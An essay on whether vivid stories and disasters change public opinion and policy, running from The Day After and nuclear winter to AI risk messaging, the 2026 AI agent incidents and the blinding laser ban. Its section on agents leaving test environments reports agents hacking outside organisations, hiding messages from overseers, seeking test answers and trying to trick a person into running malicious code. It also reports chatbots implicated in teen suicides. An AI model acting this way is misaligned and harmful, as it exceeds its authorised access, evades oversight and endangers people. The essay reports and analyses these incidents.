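On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Its writer, Edward Hume, used Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* as one of his sources. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, while *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts it at over 80 million. There were no photographs of a nuclear attack on an American city, so the film-makers had to invent what a camera would have seen. Researchers knew the broadcast date in advance and could question people before and after it, which left an unusually good record of what the audience thought.

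### *The Day After* and its audience

The film follows a doctor, a farming family, students and airmen through the attack and the weeks after it. The farmers scoff when the government tells them to scrape off their poisoned topsoil and plant again. In the last scene, the doctor, dying of radiation sickness, weeps in the ruins of his home. The director, Nicholas Meyer, wanted to contradict officials who had said a nuclear war was survivable. One of them, Thomas K. Jones of the Defense Department, had said everyone would make it if there were "enough shovels to go around".

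Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties and expected many new recruits. Conservatives expected hysteria, but neither happened. One child asked when it was supposed to be scary, and telephone lines for distressed viewers were mostly quiet.

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of the research, found that the film had made people think more about nuclear war and picture it as even worse, with fewer survivors, less food and less medical care. The extra attention faded within several weeks. More than a dozen studies, conducted from minutes to months after the broadcast, found no change in what people wanted the government to do about nuclear weapons. Crossen and colleagues surveyed random national samples by telephone before and after the film on the same evening and found only one surprising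 change, a rise in support for President Reagan.

Opinion had little room to move, since about 77% of Americans already favoured a freeze if the Soviet Union joined in. People who had not watched the film also thought more about nuclear war afterwards, probably because of the publicity. A study that only compared viewers with non-viewers would therefore have missed part of the effect.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, argued that polls about government policy had missed much of the film's effect. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People had become more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war, less keen to survive one, and less confident that they could do anything to prevent it. Yet more of them said they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. Fiske had found no effect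 on people's confidence in their own political influence, so the evidence on that point conflicts. The people who did contact antinuclear groups mostly wanted information.

Fiske found the same pattern in a study of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a documentary made from footage that Japanese cameramen had shot in the two cities. It made viewers more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but it did not change their views on nuclear policy. This suggests that the fictional film's weak results were not due to its showing actors instead of real victims.

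Koch and Wells's written description of burns and radiation sickness, by contrast, nearly halved approval of a president's nuclear strike. Their respondents were judging an imaginary war for the first time, whereas most people in 1983 had held views on the arms race for years. Vivid material may influence people more when they have not already formed a view.

Researchers do not appear to have published a similar study of *A House of Dynamite*, the 2025 film in which American officials have less than 20 minutes to respond to a single missile. Such a study would be harder because people watch streamed films on different evenings.

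### What Reagan took from it

President Reagan, who had the authority to order a nuclear strike, watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David six weeks before the public saw it. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

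In his entry for 18 November, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that the government would "take it over" and say it showed why existing policy had to continue. His secretary of state, George Shultz, did this on ABC straight after the film. He said it showed that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable", and that this was why the United States had nuclear weapons. The film never showed who had started the war or how anyone could have prevented it, so both supporters and opponents of the policy could use it.

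Overpeck sees no immediate effect of *The Day After* on Reagan's foreign policy, and the United States kept placing new nuclear missiles in Europe. But four years later, Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated those missiles. David Craig, a television producer interviewed in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), says in the subtitle of his book that the film helped end the Cold War.

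The diary is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, but only weak evidence for Craig's claim. On the day he called the film propaganda, Reagan also had a "most sobering" briefing on the plans for responding to a nuclear attack, and wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. Earlier that month, the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for a nuclear first strike. The treaty also needed a willing Soviet leader, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not take office until 1985.

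### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan described another disaster that no one had seen in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. He and four colleagues, led by Richard Turco, published the calculations in *Science* that December. They reasoned that nuclear explosions would set cities on fire and that the smoke would rise too high for rain to wash it out. The smoke would spread around the Northern Hemisphere within one or two weeks and block most of the sunlight. In many of the cases they modeled with several thousand megatons of explosions, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons could have large effects if the bombs hit cities.

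This gave campaigners an argument they could not make with photographs from Hiroshima, that a country might starve even if it destroyed its enemy in a surprise attack and suffered no retaliation.

In a *New York Times* interview in February 1985, Reagan compared nuclear winter to the year after a great volcanic eruption, when snow fell in July. A month later the Defense Department told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. The government had accepted the description of the disaster without changing its policy, as it had with *The Day After*.

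But the public may not have felt much closer to war. In a University of Chicago thesis, Powell finds that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was falling when the film and the theory appeared.

Other scientists soon found problems with the calculations. Turco's group had used a model with no oceans, which store heat and would have kept the land warmer. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model and got much milder cooling, closer to autumn than to winter. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan had warned that the smoke could damage harvests in South Asia, but it stayed too low to spread far, and the harvests did not fail.

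Sagan's public prediction about the Kuwait oil fires proved wrong, and sceptics have cited it ever since, although the fires were not a fair test of nuclear winter because the theory depends on smoke rising much higher. People who warn of a disaster that has never happened risk giving sceptics another failed prediction to cite each time they name a smaller event as a sign of it.

Later models revived concern about nuclear winter. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. These estimates depend heavily on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from 100 small weapons and found that very little soot would rise that high.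 Critics replied that the simulated city contained too little material to burn.

After four decades, researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be, and they cannot settle the question by experiment. But governments have discussed it seriously, including at the humanitarian conferences of 2013 and 2014. It probably helped that the theory began with things people had seen, such as burning cities and volcanic eruptions, and that other scientists could check each step.

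### *Slaughterbots* and *AI 2027*

In 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, made *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them. They showed it to diplomats in Geneva who were discussing autonomous weapons. The name was still in use in October 2025, when a survey by Clearer Thinking, which makes online tools for better reasoning, used "slaughterbots" as the ordinary label for armed AI drones. No one seems to have studied viewers before and after they watched the film.

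Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, objected that the film ignored defences against small drones and made mass attacks on civilians look much easier than they would be. Russell and others answered that such defences did not work well enough to protect ordinary people. Viewers could not settle this engineering disagreement by watching the film.

*AI 2027* is a written scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, the systems kill almost everyone. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, said in a May interview that he had read it. Two months later his government published an AI Action Plan, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues,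 2025) cites as favouring faster development over reducing risks. Like Reagan, Vance could take a frightening scenario seriously without adopting the policy its creators wanted.

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for a campaign group, think *AI 2027* drew attention but led to little public action because people underestimate exponential growth, which makes the story feel unrealistic. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. Critics can also declare the scenario wrong once the year in its title has passed, although its authors offered it as only one way things could go.

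A vivid story can also draw attention to the wrong danger. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear war encourages all-or-nothing thinking, and that a nuclear winter, with its slow, tangled disruption, is a better comparison. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one scholar says that superintelligence makes wonderful stories, but that this doesn't mean "that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

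Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the worry that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing.

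The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fits the worry that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms, but the larger third experiment did not confirm it. In every group, people thought the immediate harms were more likely than extinction. This is fairly good evidence against distraction among newspaper readers, but it cannot show whether governments or researchers have limited attention to divide.

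### Do stories work better than arguments?

Most experiments on AI messages show that people become more concerned after reading or watching almost anything about the danger. In a study described in *Paper summary*, 500 participants saw news articles or videos about human extinction from AI, and their average estimate of its probability rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles. However, people who answer the same question twice, with an alarming news item in between, can easily guess what the researchers expect.

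Plain argument can also change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a talk at Harvard, in which those who knew least about the subject changed their views most. The respondents had chosen to attend, and the speaker co-wrote the paper.

A better test compares a story with facts about the same danger. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read either a story about one victim or statistics about harms such as deepfakes, biased face recognition and AI-designed chemical weapons. Both versions increased concern, but the stories increased it by only about 0.06 more on the researchers' scale, which is consistent with the very small effects in recent research on charity. The most compelling story, about a nerve agent, was the only one that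 described an imagined future event.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), parents read either a factual report or a letter from someone living in a hotter future, in some cases their own child. Neither kind of letter increased support for climate policies or willingness to donate compared with the report.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues had more success in *The As-If Machine* (2026) by letting people help write the story. Participants described their circumstances to an AI system, which began a story about their own lives and suggested phrases as they continued it. One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

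| | Compared with an expert's story | Compared with writing about something unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy views | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite attack: policy views | 0.54 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 would move an average person to about the 71st percentile of the comparison group, which is a large shift for a few minutes of writing. The risk felt closer in both experiments, but policy views changed substantially only on satellites, where few people had firm opinions. This again suggests that vivid material works best on new questions. An AI catastrophe might be one, although Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test it. They also did not compare their stories with plain arguments, and they questioned people immediately afterwards.

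Making a danger feel closer in time is not enough to change people's views on policy either. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Americans who read that human-level AI could arrive within a few years barely changed their views.

Overall, stories seem slightly better than factual accounts at raising concern, but not reliably better at changing what people want done. The facts about what would happen probably matter more than whether they are told as a story.

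### Extinction as a message

Campaigners also want to know which danger to talk about. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which were most and least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar result from a March 2026 randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by the research group Social Change Lab. Extinction scored 14 on an index of willingness to act, where environmental harm scored 100.

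Rankings like these only compare messages with each other, so even the message that comes last may persuade some people. And someone who signs a petition about chatbots and children may not support the rules that would prevent a catastrophe.

Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that *The Day After* was also about mass death. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many could remember the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover. This difference is real but explains less than they suggest, because the film drew attention to nuclear war without changing views on policy, even though its viewers had seen those pictures.

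Some people dismiss AI catastrophe as science fiction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince conservatives in focus groups that summer. A second round of groups took the danger more seriously after hearing about a real incident, though the script had also changed in other ways. Engagious also found that participants in the first round supported specific safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true more widely, campaigners may not need to convince people of the worst case to win support for rules against it.

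### Fear with something to do

Another objection is that frightening people makes them give up, as Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents partly did. Fiske's review suggests that what people did about the threat of nuclear war depended partly on what they thought would work. Most Americans expected to die in a nuclear war and did nothing about it. Antinuclear activists also expected to die, but they thought about it more often and believed that citizens could help prevent a war. Survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, believed that nobody could prevent a war but that they could live through it.

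Experiments on fear support this. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages had a moderate effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do and that it would work, and the researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired. Much of this research was about health, where people can act alone, for example by quitting smoking or getting vaccinated. Preventing a nuclear war or regulating an AI company takes many people, so the advice has to be about joining others.

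An Oxford master's study of 1,200 Americans, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, found something similar for AI. Fear made people rate the danger higher and was a major reason for supporting a pause in AI development. Showing that regulation could work seemed to matter even more than fear in building support for regulation.

*The Day After* frightened viewers without advising them what to do. An antinuclear group had obtained the telephone number 800-NUCLEAR and wanted to advertise it during the film, but ABC refused to run the advertisement that evening or for 48 hours afterwards.

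## AI incidents so far and whether they can serve as warnings

AI systems have already harmed people, one person at a time, and some of the victims' families have testified about it. The incidents that most resemble the start of a loss of control over AI had no visible victims.

### Parents before the Senate

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide at length with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. On 16 September 2025, Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. A mother from Texas also testified, without giving her name; her son had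 survived but was living in a treatment centre.

Raine told the senators that ChatGPT had started as a homework helper and become "a confidant and then a suicide coach". He said it had mentioned suicide to Adam 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. He could give an exact count because the conversations were still on record. These parents could also quote the words their children had read, whereas Yoshito Matsushige could only describe the streetcar he had not photographed in Hiroshima.

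The records did not settle what caused the deaths. In November 2025 OpenAI told the court that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI introduced parental controls two weeks after the hearing, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November. The testimony may have sped up these changes, but both companies also faced lawsuits, bad publicity and a federal inquiry, and OpenAI had promised the controls before the hearing.

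In October 2025 California passed a companion chatbot law that Garcia had campaigned for. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours to take a break. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many such chatbots away from children. Later that month Senators Josh Hawley, who had chaired the hearing, and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors.

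None of these measures deals with catastrophic risk. California had passed a separate law in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That law developed from a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 and an expert report he then commissioned, not from the parents' testimony. The parents got rules about the harm they had described, much as the 1963 test ban dealt with fallout but not with the weapons.

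### Agents that left their test environments

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test how well they could hack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages. They reached the internet and searched other organisations' systems for answers to the test. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to do this, and the break-in did not improve their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but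 the agents carried on.

A team at OpenAI had already noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. Security staff repaired it, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs. The company had treated its first warning as an ordinary security fault.

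Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). Two of the three organisations had not noticed (Chan, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, 2026). In August, Britain's AI Security Institute said that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions in its own tests. In one case, an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, 2026).

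Like strontium-90, these intrusions left nothing to photograph, and people learned of them only from technical records. But parents in St. Louis could send their children's teeth to an independent laboratory, while the AI companies held most of the records of what their agents had done. OpenAI did publish its findings, and the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. The public would have known much less if the companies had kept quiet.

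### The European inquiries

The European Union already had a law it could try to apply, the AI Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents as the first test of the rules. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of the Euronews story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

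By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. They could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that officials also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisation based in the EU. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

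The inquiries may fail because the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Geneva Protocol gave governments a rule to apply to Halabja, and the AI Act has played a similar part here. Officials could ask questions without waiting for a new law. But an existing rule covers only what its drafters foresaw, and they may not have foreseen an AI system that causes harm before it goes on the market.

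### Would a limited disaster lead to agreement?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to do little about catastrophic risk until something like this happens on a larger scale. They argue that the danger is too abstract for most politicians and voters, and that a real disaster would make it concrete. For a time, measures that had seemed extreme would become possible.

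Past disasters give this view some support.

| Event | What existed beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | An American regulator; almost no harm abroad | Reforms in the United States, no treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A decade of research, a UN forum, substitutes for the chemicals | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl reactor disaster, 1986 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with Soviet and Western members | Two treaties within five months |
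| Covid-19, from 2020 | The World Health Organization, but a dispute over the virus's origin | A treaty after more than three years of talks, without the United States |

Governments agreed fastest when harm had crossed borders, its cause was clear, and they already had an organisation that could draft a treaty. Four well-known cases cannot prove that these conditions are necessary. Even Chernobyl, the best example, produced modest treaties. They oblige governments to warn each other of a nuclear accident and set up a system for requesting help, but do not regulate how reactors are built or run.

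Sceptics expect a limited AI disaster to change little. Companies could blame users, fix the particular fault and carry on. People could argue about the cause, or conclude from their survival that AI disasters are manageable. A shock can also make governments develop technology faster. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, the United States spent heavily on science and education to catch up. A government that learns that an AI system can break into other computers may want one of its own.

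The incidents so far support much of this. OpenAI blamed misuse in the Raine case. It could not blame misuse for the Hugging Face hack, because no human had directed the agents, but it could point to the reduced safeguards and promise better ones. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington a week after the disclosure to press for the quick release of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the hack.

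Hugging Face, the victim, did not ask for restrictions either. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that safety required openness and "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). His company's business is sharing AI models, so he had a commercial reason to favor openness, but he may be right that defenders need good tools. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), however, reports new calls for curbs on the technology. Both sides found support for what they already believed, as happened with *The Day After*.

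There is also some evidence that the incident served as a warning. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its most advanced training and said it would slow the growth of its models' abilities if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic urged other companies to search their own records as it had done. European regulators started asking questions within three months. This is a considerable response to an incident that injured nobody, though most of these measures depend on the companies' continued goodwill, and none is an international agreement.

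A worse incident might be a stronger warning, but if the company could still shut its agents down, people might assume that this would always be possible.

Some people think politicians don't need to wait for a disaster before acting on AI. They argue that politicians could often ignore other dangers until voters were angry, but an AI catastrophe could kill the politicians too, so they should act once they understand this. The atomic bomb gives good reason to think leaders can take a forecast seriously, since governments grasped its power before anyone had exploded one. But the governments that understood that forecast best in the early 1940s responded by building the bomb.

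### What the polls can and cannot tell

Americans were uneasy about AI before the July disclosures. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% were worried about its increased use, compared with 68% in 2023 (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI*, 2026). In September the same pollsters found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier and the highest figure since they began asking in March.

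The September rise is weak evidence that the incidents mattered. The poll covered 1,277 people and had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, so a 3-point rise could be chance. Both the August and September figures also date from after the disclosures, so later news may explain any real change between them. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) mentions that an Anthropic researcher had resigned that month over fears for humanity, and that 69% of respondents had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

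Comparisons over longer periods show a clearer change but are even harder to tie to an event. The share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. In the same survey, nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, which could explain the mood even if the incidents with escaped agents had no effect.

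Most people already think AI could be dangerous. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from late September, 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others. The July incidents don't fit that fear very well, because nobody involved meant any harm.

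YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That gap could make it easier to dismiss concern about the next incident as partisan. Even so, 55% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents thought slower development would be good, and only 13% thought it would be bad. As with the nuclear freeze in 1983, the public may already agree with the campaigners while policy stays much the same.

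### Hiroshima as an analogy

People who hope for a useful warning shot often have Hiroshima in mind, as Yvette Cooper did in her essay. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their four subjects are governments' first attempts to control the new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Victims and public opinion are not among them. Hiroshima appears mainly as a contrast, with several works arguing that the bombing produced a unified response to nuclear danger and that no such consensus exists about AI.

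That contrast makes 1945 look much more united than it was. Most Americans approved of the bombings, and the Soviet Union sped up its own bomb project. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who studies the IAEA, accepts that AI has no equivalent to the survivor testimony from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The IAEA, the first international nuclear authority, was created more than a decade after the bombings. When Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, he also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and turn public attention away from weapons.

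Critics of the analogy also say that AI is software with many uses, is developed by private companies, and is harder to detect than uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful even if the two cases don't match closely. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies would fail, and make ambitious proposals more respectable by showing that governments once considered similar ones.

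A historical study in the review, by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, finds that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed plans that would normally have seemed naive, including international control of all dangerous nuclear work. The bomb's spectacular impact helped make this possible. But the main American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed amid growing Cold War hostility. Another study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to keep the American lead. Hiroshima thus led governments to consider radical ideas, as the hopeful side of the debate over warning shots would predict, but they reached no agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from a single case.

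The review's most practical advice for small incidents comes from the regulation of nuclear power and aviation, where investigators routinely study accidents and near misses. One author recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. If OpenAI had applied such a rule to unauthorised internet access, the team that noticed it in May would have had to report it, and more senior staff might have understood the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face.

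### Harm that deserves attention for its own sake

Some people concerned about AI say openly that they hope for a warning shot. Others object that this means hoping for strangers to die so that voters will understand an argument. The objection is strong, and the poor record of warning shots strengthens it, since the deaths might achieve nothing. It does not apply to preparing laws and institutions in case a disaster happens anyway.

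A similar objection applies to how people use harms that have already occurred. Garcia and Raine asked senators to protect other children from chatbots. Their testimony helped bring about some of what they asked for, but it would count as a failure if judged by whether it led to rules on catastrophic risk. Treating their sons' deaths mainly as a warning about larger harms would also give companies an excuse to discuss the distant future and neglect the children using their products now. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that newspaper readers, at least, can worry about both present and future harms.

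The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki wanted medical care and compensation as well as the abolition of nuclear weapons. Their organization, Nihon Hidankyo, demanded care and compensation from its founding. In 1957 Japan passed a law that gave survivors free health checks and paid for treatment of illnesses the state attributed to the bombs, sixty years before governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

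## Rules agreed before harm: blinding lasers and AI in nuclear launch decisions

In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind soldiers, although hardly anyone had used one. Since 2022 seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that people, not AI systems, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. No machine has ever started a nuclear war, so in this case too, something other than large numbers of victims persuaded governments.

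### The Red Cross and blindness

A laser can blind because the eye focuses its beam on the retina, where it burns the light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. Armies had long used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and by the 1980s some were developing lasers to aim at people. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again in 1986, with Switzerland, at an international Red Cross conference. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that most governments knew nothing about the weapons and took them for science fiction.

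The International Committee of the Red Cross, where Doswald-Beck was a senior lawyer, then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Specialists in lasers and eye medicine worked out what the weapons would do. Surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether blinding soldiers was already illegal, but most wanted a treaty.

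Medical evidence helped show the harm blinding lasers would do, as survivors' testimony had for nuclear weapons. Doctors could describe the injury before any army had inflicted it on a large scale, because they already knew how retinal damage affects sight and how often sudden blindness leads to severe depression. Each soldier's injury would be the same however many were blinded, so a few cases were a good guide to many.

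The Red Cross also used an image of an older weapon's victims. In 1994 it published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Readers who had never heard of laser weapons already thought of gas as shameful, and by using the picture the Red Cross encouraged them to think of lasers the same way.

A laser may have blinded one soldier before such weapons were banned. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and went blind. The Red Cross called him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser. But it said in a 1998 press release that the ban on blinding lasers was the first time since 1868 that governments had outlawed a weapon before anyone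 used it in battle (reproduced in *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, Acronym Institute, 1998). The two statements are hard to reconcile. The second also leaves out the 1899 ban on gas shells, which nobody had yet developed.

### Why the United States changed its position

In January 1995, at the last meeting before the treaty conference, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers and only the United States opposed one. According to Human Rights Watch, American military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding enemy soldiers was legal. The US army was about to order a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Its official purpose was to jam enemy sights and sensors.

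That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a sales leaflet in which it promised to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Doswald-Beck thinks the two products helped the campaign, because officials who had thought such weapons were decades away could now see one for sale. The products also suggested that the weapons would spread quickly to many armies.

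In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser programmes, which helped prompt a high-level review at the Pentagon. In July, 51 members of Congress signed a letter to the defense secretary, William Perry. On 1 September he announced that the United States would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations to ban them. On 5 October, during the treaty conference in Vienna, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop work on its rifle-mounted laser.

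The Pentagon explained that it had "an opportunity to stop a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon". This motive was at least partly self-interested, since American soldiers would have been targets for cheap foreign lasers. The Norinco leaflet may therefore have mattered as much as the medical evidence. Doswald-Beck, who campaigned for the ban, does not separate the influence of the two.

The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It bans members from using lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. When members use other lasers, they must take all feasible precautions against blinding people. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate.

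The protocol does not cover accidental blinding by lasers aimed at optical equipment. This may leave a loophole, because a laser aimed at binoculars also hits the eyes of the person looking through them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call such blinding an accident.

Doctors had less influence on the details. An eye specialist told delegates that the standard eye-chart test measures blurred vision, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. The delegates kept an eye-chart figure in the definition of blindness anyway, because they wanted a number for judging whether someone had broken the rule. One delegation added that its weapons designers needed the figure.

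### Was the weapon easy to give up?

Armies did not lose much from the ban, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Perry called other military lasers "absolutely vital" in his announcement, and the protocol allows all the uses he listed. Britain and the United States also insisted on wording that would not expose their soldiers to war crimes charges for blinding someone by accident.

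The same conference strongly supports this objection. Governments had called it to tighten the rules on landmines, which had maimed great numbers of people and received far more public attention than lasers. The landmine talks broke down in Vienna, but the delegates agreed on the laser protocol in four half-day sessions. So a weapon with almost no victims was easier to ban than one with many thousands, probably because armies relied on mines but not yet on blinding lasers. The landmine victims still contributed to the laser ban, since without the outcry over mines there would have been no conference at which to negotiate it.

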